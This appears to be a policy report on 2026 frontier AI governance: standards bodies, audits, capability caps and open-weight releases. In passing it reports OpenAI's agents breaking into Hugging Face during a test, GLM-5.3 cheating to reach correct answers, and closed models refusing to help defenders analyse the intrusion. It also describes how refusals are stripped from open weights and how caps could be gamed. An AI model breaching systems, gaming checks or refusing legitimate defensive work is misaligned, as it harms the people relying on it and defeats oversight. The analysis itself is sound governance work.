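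The two governments' tests could also interfere with each other. A draft of the American order would have had companies share a model up to 90 days before release, and according to Axios it was unclear whether they could still give the model to allied countries that wanted to run their own tests. The order President Trump signed in June 2026 shortened the period to 30 days. It also gave several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency, 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process, as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported.

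Keeping test questions secret stops companies from training their models on them, but secrecy can also hide the pass mark from newcomers and rivals. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports concern in the industry that CAISI lacks the money and expertise to examine increasingly complex models.

Private organizations have tried to fill some of the gap. In early 2026 METR assessed four companies in a single exercise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that auditors with deep access to a company's private information check its claims about safety and security, at one of four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited review, and the highest is continuous checking meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. An auditor who can read the records of a test may also be able to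 judge how hard the company tried to draw out the model's ability.

### A standards body for the frontier

The most ambitious plan for common tests came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July 2026, his *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees US brokerage firms. The firms fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it.

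The body Hassabis proposes would choose a set of benchmarks and keep them up to date. A model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". Frontier Labs would share each new model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body, together with federal agencies and national laboratories, would test the model for cyber and biological dangers, signs of deception and attempts to get round its safeguards. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States.

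The proposal addresses several problems of comparison. Developers would help write the first tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that companies could not train for them. It would replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the danger became serious enough.

According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis hoped to see the watchdog working within months, ideally before the end of the year, and said the other leading companies broadly agreed. A week later, Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that support was building. By then, the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop on the same model.

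FINRA is a closer precedent for setting rules of conduct and checking whether firms follow them than for the AI body's main job, which would be testing every leading model before release. FINRA generally has little to do with vetting particular investments before they go on sale, as Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog* points out.

### How the government dropped out

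Officials presented the plan to Trump and to several AI companies in mid-August. In the week of 17 August, Trump discussed it by phone with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. According to a Politico report relayed by Mint, a senior White House official said that Zuckerberg opposed the idea. Another person briefed on the call said that Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to reverse course, only to appoint people who shared the president's preference for light regulation.

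Constantin (2026) reports in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that by early September the White House was considering two industry-run options, the FINRA-style body and a voluntary ratings scheme like the one the Motion Picture Association runs for films. Constantin sees this as part of a pattern in which proposals for binding review become voluntary after companies speak to the administration.

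A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, attributes this to opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). There was no public sign of a launch by early December.

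According to 李, the authority would do four things:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out what companies must do to fulfil the voluntary promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors

The third of these might be the most valuable, because many of the promises in the safety frameworks are too vague for anyone to check. A common definition would give critics a clear standard to hold a company to. The founders had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself, or how it would divide that work with CAISI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the authority's enforcement powers were still undefined.

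Membership was also unsettled. 李 reports that Meta and many open-weight developers would probably be outside the first round of assessments, partly because nobody had fixed the definition of a frontier model, though the standards could apply to them later if their models reached the threshold. Hassabis had proposed a much broader framework, which could cover any model above the benchmarks, open or closed, from any country, and a board with seats for open-source representatives. If the authority began with its three founders, it would include a fifth of the frontier group.

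A company that is left out avoids the delay and expense of the tests, which gives it an advantage over the members. But the members write the first tests around their own models and ways of working, and a company that joins later has to accept those tests or argue for changes from a weak position.

### The White House accord

On 29 September the White House produced a separate one-page accord with a different membership, signed by Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers. Each company sets up controls on its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks them, an independent outside auditor checks them again, and a board committee oversees the results. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and no agency supervises it.

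In early December, officials and companies agreed that the companies would hire their outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Board committees will aim to meet for their first review by the same January date.

These deadlines make the accord easier to check than most earlier pledges, since a company will either have hired an auditor by the new year or not. They do little to make the audits comparable, because the accord names no auditors and sets no technical standards for what they must examine. Five developers could hire five firms that look at different things. The companies will also probably choose their auditors before SAFA exists to certify any. If SAFA later sets strict requirements, some companies may have to replace auditors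 they have just hired, so they will have a reason to argue for looser requirements.

| Scheme | Who decides what to test | Developers covered at first | Government's role | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's proposal | New body with independent experts on its board | Any above set benchmarks | Federal oversight | Draft order stalled |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The authority | Undecided; Meta and many open-weight developers probably outside | None | Planned |
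| White House accord | Each company and its auditor | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI | Signatory, but no supervising agency | First deadline 31 December |
| Australian AI Standards | Government, with its AI Safety Institute | All frontier companies operating in Australia | New regulator with penalties | Legislation planned |

The Australian plan is the only one of the four that starts with a legal duty. Piper Alderman reports that frontier companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models if they wanted to operate in the country.

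### Would the companies be grading themselves?

Credit-rating agencies are the usual warning about letting companies pay for their own evaluation. Banks paid the agencies to rate the banks' products, and the public lost trust in the arrangement in the 2008 financial crisis. Nguyen and colleagues see the same conflict of interest in an industry-funded AI body. FINRA addresses this kind of conflict by having more public governors than industry ones, but the researchers note a persistent worry that the public governors acquire conflicts of interest of their own and the board's priorities shift.

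Hassabis replies that testing needs a great deal of computing power and very skilled staff, and that industry is the most likely source of the money. This is a fair point about the money, but it doesn't settle who should control it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that only neutral funders pay for writing the standards, that companies pay for shared testing tools, and that institutions with a record of serving the public carry out the evaluations. This would keep companies from paying the people who decide what "safe" means, but it would require a neutral funder, and none had come forward.

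The early list of candidates for SAFA's posts suggests that independence would be hard to achieve. 李 reports that the working group had discussed Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, as possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet contacted everyone on the list. Both are obvious choices for their expertise, but both already help evaluate or govern the companies concerned. So few people can test frontier models well that any such body would have trouble finding experts without ties to a developer, a government tester or an established evaluator.

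### A club, a cartel or a low bar

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that everyone agrees guardrails are needed, and that the dispute is over "who writes them" and whose interests they protect. Cohere has published its own safety framework, which suggests that Gomez's objection is not simply a dislike of rules, though his company would benefit if its larger rivals had less influence.

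The founders can answer that the tests would not apply to companies like Cohere. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and let any developer earn the "Frontier Lab" label by building a good enough model. This protects small companies only until they catch up. They then face the full set of tests, which their competitors helped write, when they most need to release quickly. An appeals process and seats for recent entrants would help them more than the exemption.

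Gomez's word also has a legal meaning. American competition law generally allows rivals to agree on a technical test. An agreement to delay products or slow development is much riskier because it limits output, as cartels do. Federal supervision can reduce that risk. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that brokers' fixed commissions were immune from antitrust suits because the Securities and Exchange Commission had the power to review them. Hassabis's original body might have been able to claim similar immunity if Congress or an agency had given it the right kind of oversight. An authority without government oversight has a weaker claim, so it could probably publish tests safely, but coordinating a slowdown would carry a serious legal risk.

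Zuckerberg objects mainly to delay. In his August 2026 letter for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, he wrote that slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to the country's leadership in AI. He proposed instead that developers give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model still in training, along with technical staff to help use them. Officials could then start fixing weaknesses in critical systems sooner, and the public would not have to wait for the finished model. The government would get access earlier than under a 30-day review, but there would still be no common pass mark, and customers and rivals would learn nothing from the process.

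In September, Zuckerberg argued that companies did not need a pact. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports a post in which he wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse model "for several months" to work on safety and security without asking others to do the same. He also argued that people will not want agents that ignore their instructions, and that a company whose product causes harm can be sued. In terms of the critical-share model, he was claiming that careful testing benefits a company whatever its rivals do, so no norm is necessary.

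That is plausible for some failures, since a customer soon notices an agent that deletes the wrong files. But a customer has no such reason to care whether the same agent would help a stranger make a biological weapon, and the people it harmed might not be customers. Lawsuits cover part of this gap, though they come after the damage, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay. TechCentral.ie's *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* notes that in August Meta agreed to a settlement worth billions of dollars over claims that it had built its social networks to get children hooked. That settlement came only after years in which millions of children had used the products.

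Zuckerberg accepts some outside checks. He called independent evaluators "industry best practice", and his August letter gave Meta's board the power to approve safety criteria and review each release against them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had found this missing that summer. He also thought an industry-wide version would be useful, and Meta signed the White House accord two weeks after his September post. His objections to SAFA seem to concern who coordinates and whether a fixed waiting period applies.

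Huang called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and "not grounded on science". One can agree with him and still want shared tests, because testing whether a model can break into a network doesn't depend on predictions about extinction, and models from four developers had already broken into real networks that year. Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly all of these companies and would lose sales in a slowdown, also signed the accord.

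### Permanent access for evaluators

While plans for a common body stalled, Dario Amodei used his September essay to commit Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. This was one of three steps in a plan to slow the industry down, and the only one he said Anthropic would take unilaterally. Unlike some clauses in the safety frameworks, the commitment did not depend on what rivals did.

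Nguyen and colleagues explain that evaluators today usually get access at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. An evaluator who annoys the company may not get access to the next model. Permanent access would reduce that pressure, and employee-level access could let the evaluator examine models that the company uses internally and has no immediate plan to release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a review limited to finished models in the month before release would have come too late.

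Having an evaluator work inside a company for months could also help show how much effort went into its tests. The evaluator can see how many attempts a model was given and what the staff left out of the system card. An evaluator with this access at several developers can judge them by one standard, even when their published tests differ.

The drawbacks grow with the number of companies involved. A person with access to every leading developer's unreleased models would know many trade secrets, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that an organization in that position would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. Another concern is who chooses the evaluator. AFP, in a report carried by TechCentral.ie, mentions an accusation that Anthropic wants to use evaluators with which it has close links, and interprets Zuckerberg's call for a "larger and more diverse ecosystem" of evaluators as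 tacit criticism on this point. Having several evaluators at each company would partly address this concern, as would a rule that a company cannot end an evaluator's access alone. Nguyen and colleagues propose multi-year agreements that tie money and access together so that a developer can't quietly withdraw either.

### When the measure is the dispute

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested perplexity as the yardstick, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text.

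A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the model gives a text of N tokens a probability of P, its perplexity on that text is P^(−1/N), so lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely options each time.

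The measure is appealing as a shared limit because anyone with access to a model's probabilities can calculate it on any text with little compute, without designing tasks or spending weeks drawing out the model's abilities. It also gives a smooth scale, whereas a model either completes a simulated attack or doesn't.

Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

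AI companies first train a model to predict text, which lowers its perplexity. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks such as fixing a program. This second stage can make the model a far better agent without improving its text prediction. If a limit applied only to perplexity, a company that reached it could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning without breaking the rule.

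Two companies also need to define perplexity carefully before they can compare it. If two models give the same passage the same probability, 2^(−80), but one splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 25, their perplexities are 16 and about 9.2, though they predicted the passage equally well. Developers can fix this by measuring per character instead of per token. It is harder to stop a company from submitting a version of its model that predicts slightly worse than the one it uses, or to find a text no company has trained on.

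A limit set relative to human ability raises another problem. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people were worse at next-token prediction than even fairly small models of the time, although those models were far below people at most useful work. The gap between a model's score and a person's on this task is therefore little guide by itself to how dangerous the model is, and developers would need another kind of test to connect particular scores to particular abilities.

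OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want to pace development, but their disagreement over which measure to use is more than technical, because the measure determines what the norm forbids. A cap on perplexity would constrain a company that improves its models mainly through larger training runs on text, and leave more freedom to one that relies on reinforcement learning. A cap on performance at long software tasks could do the reverse. Each company knows roughly where its own models stand on each measure, so it can work out which cap it would reach first.

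The choice resembles the naming game, except that in the experiments no name was worth more than another and players gained only by agreeing. Suppose each of two developers gains 3 if both adopt its preferred measure, 2 if both adopt the other's, and nothing if they differ. Each would rather accept the other's measure than have no common one, but each also gains by holding out if it expects the other to give in, so they can lose a lot of time even though both want an agreement. Kaplan's decision to publish figures on a measure he thinks is poor at least lets the two companies start reporting the same number while they argue about whether to limit it.

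## How do open-weight releases affect norms?

Many of the practices described so far assume that a developer still controls its model after releasing it. At least eight of the fifteen frontier developers publish the weights of some of their models, and so permanently give up control of those models. They can test a model before release as easily as other developers can, but they cannot monitor or recall copies that people have downloaded.

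### What a developer gives up

A developer that hosts its own model can look for misuse, block a customer, improve a filter after someone gets round it, or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026. Once the weights are public, anyone with the right hardware can run the model without the developer seeing how they use it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, points out that the developer loses these options permanently. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people with the weights can often remove these refusals by altering the model.

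A licence is a weak substitute for control over how a model is used. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited this.

| Practice | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for misuse | Developer can see requests | Only whoever hosts a copy can see them |
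| Staged access | Lasts as long as the developer likes | Ends when the weights come out |
| Improving safeguards | Reaches every user | Reaches only users who choose the new version |
| Recall | Possible | Impossible |
| Notifying victims of misuse | Possible once the developer detects it | Developer rarely learns of it |
| Testing before release | Possible | Possible, but has to allow for altered versions |
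| Filtering training data | Possible | Possible |
| Publishing test results | Possible | Possible, and outsiders can repeat the tests |

Monitoring is somewhat more feasible than the table suggests, because the largest open models are hard to run. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for it uses at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most people who want to use K3 therefore need a company to host it, and that company could watch for misuse. Moonshot also has some influence over the biggest hosts, since its licence requires them to sign a separate agreement, as ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* explains. But a government or a rich criminal group can rent the chips, and models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match frontier models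 within a year, according to a 2025 finding included in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Filtering training data is attractive for open models because removing a model's refusals can't expose dangerous material it never learned, although someone could still teach it that material. How much filtering helps depends on what the developer removes. Reflection AI, an American start-up outside the fifteen, released its first model, Beam, in October 2026. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the training text, and will aim future filters at individual harms. A rival could match this practice, and truthfully say that it filtered its data, without removing anything about weapons.

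### Several releases before a rule

The lag between closed and open models determines how long developers have to agree on a rule before the capability it covers becomes public. Raschka measures the lag from the release of the earliest closed model that scored at least as high on a fixed index to the date the developer published the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model released 64 days before it. By 3 December 2026 no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Most major open models were two to six months behind when they came out.

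In cybersecurity the lag seems to be longer. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026, while AISI had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and estimated a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Open models may do better on questions that their developers have already seen or that appear in their training data.

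Suppose a closed model reaches a dangerous capability, and developers immediately begin a practice for handling it that takes two years to settle. That is slightly faster than safety frameworks, which took up to 27 months to reach a majority of the Seoul signatories. Suppose also that once an open model reaches the same capability, another open model at or above that level comes out every three months. If the first open model arrives three months after the closed one, seven come out before the practice settles, the last in month 21. If the first arrives after seven months, six do, and if it arrives after ten months, the gap from private tests, five do.

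To settle a rule before the first open release, developers would need to agree within three to seven months. Even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, American nuclear utilities took nine months to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

Rules that settle late are a bigger problem for open-weight models than for hosted ones. If a rule settles in month 24, a developer can still apply it to a hosted model released in month 1 by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. It cannot do this for open-weight models released in the meantime. Some of those models will pose less risk by then, because defenders will have fixed many of the software flaws the models could find. Knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon probably stays useful for longer.

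Events in 2026 followed the first part of this timetable closely. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Within five months, Zhipu had published the weights of GLM-5.3, which could also build complete cyberattacks by itself. Fasano and colleagues don't claim that the two models are equally good. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but a government tester and a private one also rated GLM-5.3 the strongest open model for cyber tasks.

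The staged release of Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders a few months' head start. They need some of that time to get fixes to users. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks after the fixes were public but before users received them.

### What OpenAI and Zhipu did before release

OpenAI adapted pre-release testing to open weights in 2025. That July, it delayed its open model, gpt-oss, for more safety tests. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) describes how OpenAI trained versions of the model to carry out malicious tasks, under controlled conditions, and measured how dangerous they became. Testing the ordinary version would have shown little about what other people could turn it into. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, and released it.

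The delay did not quickly set the precedent that Özcan and colleagues had thought it might. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards also appeared, which suggests OpenAI was right to test for them.

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the best open model for cyber tasks at the time, about level with a Claude model from February, and noted that Zhipu had reported no cyber benchmark results. SaferAI, which had earlier scored the safety frameworks, then tested the model itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cyber or potentially harmful biology, and was only a few months behind the best closed models on them. AISI also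 found that safeguards barely hindered its own tests.

These results concern the model as Zhipu released it, before anyone altered it. Refusals stop people who lack the skill or patience to alter a model, and they stay in place for everyone who uses an unaltered copy through a host. They are useful in these cases even though holders of the weights can often undo them, which might reasonably lead a developer to put little effort into them.

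Refusals also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face was investigating the intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July, leading American closed models refused to process the evidence because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used one of Zhipu's GLM models instead, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Refusing all of SaferAI's tasks would therefore not have been ideal either.

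Zhipu took more care with its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios reported that the company announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safeguards, and would give selected security partners access in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their most capable cyber models and have set no end date for this requirement.

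Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 after two weeks of staged access. The testing firm Irregular ran the published version through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Zhipu had adopted staged access, which ends when the weights are released, but had built few safeguards into the weights.

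### No worse than what is already available

OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss with the most common argument for open release, which is that another model adds little danger if people can already download one that is just as dangerous. Researchers call this added danger marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* sets out a procedure for estimating it: identify a specific threat, assess existing defences, and compare what a person could do with the open model to what they could do with closed models and older tools such as a search engine. It found that few studies of misuse had done this rigorously.

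Beam is an example of this argument in practice. Reflection AI rated the model's risk as "Limited" in biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, which under its rules means that the model does not materially expand the threats beyond those from comparable open models. On a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of the 13 open models compared and about twice the 31% reference score for human experts. GLM-5.2 scored 60.7%, a difference of one answer in 300, as each model took the 100-question test three times.

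By the marginal standard, Reflection's rating is sound, at least on this test. Someone who wanted that knowledge could already get it from GLM-5.2, and FutureSearch ranks Beam only tenth among open-weight models on a general index. But if the standard had been that a model must not know more than experts about dangerous pathogens, all 13 models would have failed.

The argument can lower the standard even if every developer applies it honestly. Suppose each is willing to release a model that scores up to 5 points higher on a test of danger than the highest-scoring open model already available. If that score starts at 40, each 5-point increase looks minor, but after eight such releases it has doubled to 80 without anyone breaking the rule. A word like "substantially" permits this because it allows some increase each time.

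A stricter rule that allowed no increase would prevent the gradual climb, but only if every developer followed it. If one company released a model that scores 60 without testing it, the rule would allow all the others to release models that score 60. The least careful developer would set the standard for the rest, as it can under a competitor-contingent clause. Özcan and colleagues object to OpenAI's reasoning on similar grounds, calling the comparison with existing models a moving target.

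Defenders of the marginal test can answer that it measures the right thing, because withholding a model does not remove its equivalents from the internet. If an attacker can download GLM-5.2, keeping Beam private protects nobody, and researchers and small companies lose a useful model. The danger rose when the first model at that level came out, so that release is to blame. Chip Huyen raised the same objection to the staged release of GPT-2.

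This answer is right about a single release that is equivalent to an earlier one, but models with similar scores can still differ in price. On tasks that both could always solve, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with the cheaper model. Comparing open and closed models on ability alone is also misleading, because the developer of a closed model can notice an attacker and block the account.

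A developer can't justify a release on the ground that someone else is about to publish something similar. If a rival's model will arrive in three months, releasing first gives attackers the capability three months earlier and defenders less time to prepare.

A developer could combine the marginal test with a fixed limit. It would compare its model with those already available, but would not publish weights above a set level of danger, whatever others had done. This limit would sometimes stop a release that added no harm, but it would not shift with other developers' releases.

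### The July letter

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an industry letter asking the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The White House had just accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling an Anthropic model, and the Treasury secretary had threatened sanctions against Chinese developers. According to ComplexDiscovery, the letter initially had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Mistral. OpenAI and Google signed within a day. Anthropic and Amazon did not sign, though Amazon released the weights of Ergo that December.

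The signatories argued that open models spread the benefits of AI, keep customers from depending on one supplier and give defenders the same kind of tools that attackers have. They also pointed out that closed systems can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. OpenAI had given them a good example three days earlier, when it disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They wanted the government to pay for shared evaluation frameworks and to deal with unlawful distillation through narrow legal measures.

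Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that open weights help competition and give customers more control, but rejected the claim that they reliably favour defenders. He proposed tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

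Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models, and Meta and Mistral publish weights. Anthropic sells access to closed models that K3 had nearly matched at a lower price.

The signatories and Amodei were closer on testing than the publicity suggested, since the signatories wanted shared evaluations and Amodei wanted everyone to take them. They had more room to disagree about what should follow a bad result. If a hosted model fails a test, its developer can add filters or limit who uses it. The developer of an open model can retrain it, but if that doesn't work, it has to either publish the weights anyway or withhold them. A compulsory test with a pass mark would therefore ban some open releases, even if nobody proposed a ban.

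A norm against publishing the weights of very capable models would require developers to disapprove of companies that do it, but two of the three established developers signed a letter defending open weights, even though they keep their own best models closed. Critics of Moonshot and Zhipu have mostly objected to how the companies trained their models or to weak safeguards, and either company could address those objections without giving up open release.

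### Does openness speed up norms?

Reflection AI argues that safety will come from research done in the open, not from "security through obscurity". If this is right, open releases should help norms settle, because outsiders can check a model without relying on its developer.

GLM-5.2 is good evidence that open weights make independent testing easier. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the release, and AISI published its cyber results the same month. Because the weights were public, neither needed Zhipu's permission or had to worry about losing access to its next model. Competitors can test open models too, as Anthropic's researchers did with GLM-5.3. Zhipu cannot quietly change a published copy, so results stay valid for the version tested.

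Open weights make part of a developer's conduct visible whether or not it wants to disclose it. xAI could leave outsiders guessing about Grok 4 by publishing no system card, but a developer that publishes weights without a card can expect someone else to publish the missing results.

Zhipu's behaviour between June and August fits the idea that outside scrutiny changes what developers do. Zhipu reported no cyber results for GLM-5.2, and outsiders soon published some. For GLM-5.3, it published scores on two cyber benchmarks, delayed releasing the weights and brought in security partners. But Zhipu had already reported a cyber score for GLM-5, and GLM-5.3 was so much better at cyber tasks that the company might have delayed the weights without that scrutiny. Outsiders had also found that GLM-5.2 refused nothing, and this did not change with GLM-5.3.

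Outside tests of an open model also come too late to affect its release. CAISI took 22 days, which is fast for a government, but anyone could download the model during that time. Such tests can influence only the next model, whereas a tester with early access to a closed model can get a flaw fixed before release, as the UK institute did with GPT-5.6. Outsiders can use the weights to learn what a model can do, but not whether its developer tested it before release or what the developer would have done if the results had been bad.

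### Releasing weights in tiers

*Beyond the Binary* starts from the lack of any common standard for when a company may publish weights. One developer can publish, after very little testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. Özcan and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic restricted because it might help with weapons, with an updated DeepSeek model that beat it on general benchmarks and was free to download. They concede that those benchmarks don't measure the same thing as Anthropic's tests, so the comparison illustrates the lack of a common standard but doesn't prove that DeepSeek's model was dangerous.

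They propose that the degree of openness depend on how safe the developer can show a model to be:

- Most models would stay open to everyone.
- If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it, as with some medical databases.
- Other researchers could use such a model in a controlled environment without getting the weights.
- Some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

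Government safety institutes would develop the thresholds and test methods, because formal international standards take too long.

The approach would spare open-weight developers an all-or-nothing choice and give critics a definite rule to cite. Its weakest part is the tier for approved researchers. If each group with a copy has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18% with 20 groups and 87% with 200. A single leak can make the model open to everyone. The controlled environment avoids this problem by keeping the weights in one place, but it rules out some of the research that makes open weights valuable, since AISI notes that certain safety studies need the weights themselves.

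Tiers would also have to cover nearly every capable developer. If one company published weights like those the others reserved for approved researchers, the restricted tier would protect very little. The planned standards body's first assessments would probably leave out many open-weight developers, so it could not provide that coverage at the start.

European law already roughly sorts models into tiers. ComplexDiscovery explains that the EU's AI Act exempts free and open-source models from two of the four basic duties on developers, unless they pose "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Computing power is easy to define in advance but is a crude guide to danger, and the European Commission is reviewing the threshold.

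Some developers appear to have begun releasing models in tiers. Alibaba published a smaller version of Qwen 3.8 under a permissive licence and restricted commercial use of the largest version. Moonshot waited 11 days between launching K3 and publishing its weights, and Zhipu waited two weeks with GLM-5.3. While a model is only hosted, its developer can monitor it, fix it or decide not to release the weights. If every developer waited and used the time for outside tests, the wait could become a norm well suited to open-weight releases.

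But delaying the weights can also be good business, since the company sells access while nobody else can host the model. @IT reported, citing an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, that the delays were getting longer and that the reasons for them were shifting from safety reviews to commercial decisions. A company that delays its weights to earn more money will stop when the delay no longer pays, even if the next model is more dangerous.

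## What shortens or prolongs the unsettled period?

Laws, accidents, competition, new developers and outside pressure could each change how long a norm takes to settle. Safety frameworks offer the best test, because companies publish them on known dates and the first is now more than three years old. But several possible causes often acted within the same few weeks, so the dates are more useful for ruling out a cause than for proving one.

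### What the laws require

In the critical-share model, a company benefits from following a practice once enough of its rivals do, and a penalty for not following it lowers the share required. A law that requires frameworks is therefore likely to spread them faster, and companies are likely to publish or revise theirs shortly before it takes effect.

California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that develop very large models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires their frameworks to cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, theft of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. Each company sets its own thresholds. It must describe how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't have to use any. It can change its framework at any time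 if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's law. An amendment cut its largest fines by 90%, bringing them close to California's, and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, reports that lawmakers in both states considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea.

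Illinois made outside checks compulsory in a law its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that large developers will need an independent audit every year from January 2028. The bill text, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer and forbids payment that depends on the result. But NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that auditors check each company against its own standards, so a vague framework will make the audit easy to pass.

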